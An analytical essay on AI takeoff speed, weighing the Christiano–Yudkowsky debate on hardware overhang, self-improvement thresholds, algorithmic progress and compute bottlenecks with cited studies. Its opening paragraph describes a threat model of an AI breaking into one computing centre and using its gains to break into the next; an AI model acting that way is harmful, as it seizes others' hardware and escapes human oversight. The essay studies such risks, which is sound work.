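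Stealing hardware could also produce a jump. The commenter who proposed the earlier rival thought that such a rival would not help against an AI that breaks into one computing centre, expands into it and uses its new abilities to break into the next. Almost no AI would try this below some chance of success, and those that did would be caught, but above that threshold the whole sequence becomes feasible. Another participant recalled Christiano arguing that slightly less advanced AIs would already have attacked the easy targets. Those attacks would help if owners then secured their machines, but this again assumes that the weaker AIs arrive early enough for anyone to respond.

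### The crossover point

Christiano's argument about self-improvement starts from the combined output of people and machines. The crossover point is when AI contributes as much to AI research as humans do. Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, while AI contributes 1/8 of a unit in the first year and doubles that each year. The table compares this with a case where AI contributes nothing until year four, when an insight arrives and spare hardware immediately lets it contribute 8 units.

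| Year | AI's contribution, gradual | Total progress | AI's contribution, sudden | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1.125 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

In the gradual case, research is 12.5% faster three years before the crossover point and 50% faster one year before. AI overtakes people when it is about as fast as they are, so the pace then should be close to what people were used to. Christiano asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He expected the doubling time at the crossover to be about a year rather than weeks.

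Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such a crossover, and asked when exactly human intelligence was just as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how much the results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be interesting to measure, but he did not think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

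A more serious limit is that the crossover argument assumes AI becomes useful gradually, which an overhang combined with a single insight would prevent. In that sudden case, AI's contribution skips the small values, so there are no years of warning. The crossover argument therefore cannot refute Yudkowsky's hardware argument without separate evidence that insights come in small pieces.

A smooth rise in AI capabilities can still leave very little time near its end. Christiano described AI doubling the speed of research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three more. If each interval were half the one before, all the later doublings would happen within 12 months of the first, however many there were, though in practice something would stop the series.

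### A threshold in self-improvement

Christiano argues in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the multiplication factor k from his nuclear pile analogy. A k of 0.999 is almost the same as a k of 1.001, but a process levels off at the first value and grows without limit at the second.

To see how quickly they separate, suppose that researchers add 1 unit of progress in every cycle and that the progress already made is multiplied by k. If x is the total after n cycles, starting from nothing, then

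x = (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

| Cycles | Total at k = 0.999 | Total at k = 1.001 | Time if a cycle lasts a day | Time if a cycle lasts a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 | about 3 months | under 2 minutes |
| 693 | 500 | about 1,000 | nearly 2 years | under 12 minutes |
| 7,000 | 999 | about 1.1 million | about 19 years | under 2 hours |

After 100 cycles the two are hard to tell apart. Without any help from researchers, progress at a k of 1.001 takes about 693 cycles to double. That is nearly two years if testing an improvement takes a day, and less than 12 minutes if it takes a second. The threshold is real, but estimating the speed of progress after crossing it also requires knowing how long a cycle lasts and how far k is above 1.

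Yudkowsky thought a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one. He reasoned by analogy with people, who took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to barely being able to build AI, a very short time on the scale of evolution. Christiano replied that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off first.

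In the threshold model, Christiano is right if k rises in small steps, because the first system above 1 then grows slowly. But if k jumps from 0.99 to 1.5, no slower takeoff comes first, and progress doubles in under two cycles. A large amount of spare hardware could cause such a jump. So neither continuity in the technology nor a threshold determines the speed of takeoff.

### Holding back and then starting

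Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Weaker systems would already exist, but nobody would have used them for AI research. When people did, several years' worth of gradual acceleration could happen at once.

When he explicitly used the word "overhang" elsewhere, he meant this kind of delay, rather than computing power that goes unused until someone has an insight. He wrote that if developers avoided training models on human ratings of their answers, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. Similarly, if developers held back spending on larger models, spending would start from a lower level and then rise faster. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now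 might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. If a year close to the danger were worth twice as much for safety work as a year now, the gain and the loss would cancel out. But he did not conclude that developers should hurry, and he thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3.

Others argued that the overhang was a reason to race, because if the smartest AIs always occupied a sizeable fraction of the world's computers, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of fast-thinking copies. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such an AI with human interests.

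## Whether hardware stands idle when insights arrive

Christiano's reply works only if people put spare computing power to use before the best programs arrive, and that depends largely on money. When he and Yudkowsky argued in September 2021, he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions before AI transformed the world, with chip makers expanding massively and bidding up the prices of what they need. In a field that crowded, the leading projects have already made the easy improvements, so nobody can get far ahead cheaply. If he is right, Yudkowsky's premise 2 fails, because buyers use new hardware as fast as factories can make it. Premise 5 also becomes doubtful, because a project that wants more machines quickly has to outbid everyone else.

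Yudkowsky replied that investment on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also thought that huge sums could go into AI and still miss the idea that mattered. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear pile for a tiny part of military research. He thought somebody might spend $1 billion on computing power for the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He said that Christiano's forecast required a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for things that people could find out but few know. He allowed that the existing rush of investment might lead directly to powerful AI, but did not think that technology usually developed that way.

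Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Many people were working on flight in 1903, counting balloons and airships, but few were building powered aeroplanes. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large field it attracts heavy investment before it overtakes the old one.

The two men interpreted AlphaGo in opposite ways. Yudkowsky pointed out that although companies were spending billions on better software, no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build a similar program. Christiano attributed the jump to the arrival of a large laboratory and proposed plotting the ratings of Go programs against research spending. He expected to find nothing unusual, though he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. On either interpretation there was a small overhang, because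 Google already owned chips that Go programmers had not been able to use, and performance jumped when one project had both the chips and the programmers. They disagree over whether this can still happen when AI is the industry buying the chips.

Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, which would leave competitors little time to use up the cheap improvements. The two also bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which shows how fast ability rose but not whether spare hardware caused the rise.

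### The growth of computing power since 2021

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, which compounds to roughly 3,000-fold in five years. Spending on those models must have grown more slowly, because computation also became cheaper. The growth in compute is very fast, but it is steady, unlike the leap in Christiano's condition. It also counts against premise 2, since developers used the new hardware to train larger models as soon as they could get it.

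Premise 5 is limited by the number of chips that already exist. An AI that wanted far more would have to wait for new factories, a delay that Yudkowsky thought it could avoid by using existing chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that AI chips took up perhaps 15% of the capacity of chip factories, so three more doublings of AI chip production would exceed that capacity. It expected growth in training compute to slow by about 2029, as money or factory capacity ran short.

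Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI that takes over idle computers becomes less plausible as developers use their chips more fully. An overhang inside a laboratory is still possible, because the owner of chips used to answer customers' questions can quickly switch them to other work it considers more valuable.

### Whether insights came in lumps

The deep learning boom began with a small overhang. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in their debate, dates the boom to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. It argues that AlexNet's most important feature was that it ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network in a week. Those chips were already on sale for video games, and the method was old. But the surplus did not last, because the computing power used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The review concludes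 that Yudkowsky was wrong to rank algorithms so far above computing power. He had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one.

The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is a better test of premise 3, that the missing insight comes in a lump. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference.

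They then trained a range of sizes of transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated to 2023 training budgets to get the breakdown below.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
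| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

One insight supplied most of the doublings, which favours Yudkowsky on premise 3. But the transformer's advantage, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, grew as developers bought more machines. If computers on the scale of 2023 had stood idle in 2017, the first transformers could have had an advantage of several hundredfold immediately, much like the hardware overhang Yudkowsky described. So the transformer supports the premises that insights are lumpy and that good programs gain a lot from hardware, but the premise that the hardware would already be there failed.

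These numbers depend on a large extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used under 10^17 calculations, while the conclusions concern models trained with about a hundred thousand times as many. Its best guess is that better software, including better training data, cuts the compute needed to train a model to a given ability tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues account for only about 2.1-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares individual models, also gives a median of about tenfold, but its estimates run from twofold to 400-fold and it calls the method quite unreliable.

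Much of the remaining progress may come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. The combinations were trained with up to 10^19 calculations and scored on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Filtering web pages more carefully is closer to Hanson's picture of many small improvements than to a single missing idea.

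Patel and Han add that efficiency was probably not the main benefit of the newer designs. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research on model design has gone into solving these problems. This weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that adding chips is enough to make a working general intelligence 100 times larger, because researchers may first have to work out how to make it run at that size.

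Finding an idea takes much less hardware than exploiting it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight H100s, powerful Nvidia AI chips. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips. However, Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, leaving out failures. The computing power used to develop new ideas has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

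Small experiments can also fail to show an idea's value. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several innovations on small language models. The innovations they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse, and matched the older methods only as the models grew. Somebody could therefore publish a decisive idea years before anyone notices what it can do, because nobody yet has the hardware to test it at scale or is willing to risk that hardware on it.

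### The machines left over from training

Training leaves an overhang even if every chip is busy, and we can roughly estimate its size. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 calculations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, while running the finished model takes about 2 per parameter for each token.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens in 100 days. The training takes

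6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 calculations

which is about 7 × 10^17 a second. Each token from the finished model takes 2 × 10^11 calculations, so the same machines can produce about 3.5 million tokens a second. That is enough for some 350,000 copies working at 10 tokens a second. If that counts as human speed, H is about 350,000 on the day training ends, although no machine was ever idle.

The size of the model drops out of the calculation. If D is the number of training tokens and T is the length of training in seconds, then

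tokens per second = (6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

where N is the number of parameters. A larger model needs more machines to train it, but each copy also costs more to run. Developers can make the surplus bigger by training a smaller model on more text. A model a tenth the size, trained on ten times the text, occupies the same machines for the same 100 days and leaves room for ten times as many copies. According to Patel and Han, the leading developers already go far in this direction, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

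The figure of 350,000 copies assumes that the hardware is as efficient at running the model as at training it. Chips that generate text often wait for data from memory, and at a tenth of the efficiency the hardware would run 35,000 copies. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning also needs more tokens per task. Even so, this is very different from Yudkowsky's case, in which the first AI needs enormous hardware and has none to spare for more copies.

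The price of running copies of an AI might limit their number before the supply of hardware does. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for Open Philanthropy, estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. He therefore expects AI to be cheaper than people at most tasks once it can do them, but adds that heavy demand could raise the price, leaving the supply of chips as the main limit.

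Christiano can reply that the previous model left a similar surplus. If a laboratory was already running 300,000 copies of a slightly worse model, the new model improves the workers but doesn't suddenly add many more. This fits his argument that AI overtakes human researchers at about the pace people are used to. The reply fails if the new model is the first that can do research without help, because the laboratory then gains hundreds of thousands of useful AI researchers when it previously had none.

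### Whether the copies would run short of experiments

Those researchers would need computers for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these two needs as separate limits on progress, alongside computing power for training new models and any human labour that AI cannot replace.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour can stand in for computing power in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. If companies buy much more computing power per researcher when it becomes cheap relative to wages, labour and computing power are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.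 Extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but the shortage limits progress if it is below 1.

The simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58. A second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, so experiments become more expensive as models grow. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference greatly affects how much the 350,000 copies would add to research. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight in research, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero.

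The data don't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. Barnett's catalogue suggests that many useful experiments are small, whereas the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale.

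Better judgement could let researchers learn more from scarce experiments. *TastyBench* describes research taste, the ability to pick the right experiment, as a multiplier on computing power. AI models showed less of it than people on at least one test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' estimated agreement was 77%. The test measures agreement with people, though, not whether the preferred research would have taught anyone more.

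The copies might also run short of computing power for training new models. Epoch AI points out that if the largest gains in software appear only at larger scales, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips may struggle to improve software quickly. But it calls the evidence for this shaky and thinks automated researchers might plausibly overcome the limit. Better training data could help them. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find simply by running tests.

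If computing power does turn out to be the limit, AI researchers would need more chips to keep accelerating. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a slow takeoff in which AI still improves AI at an increasing rate, but only as machines also take over the physical work of making computers. In her scenario, the change from automated science to an unrecognisable world therefore takes years rather than months.
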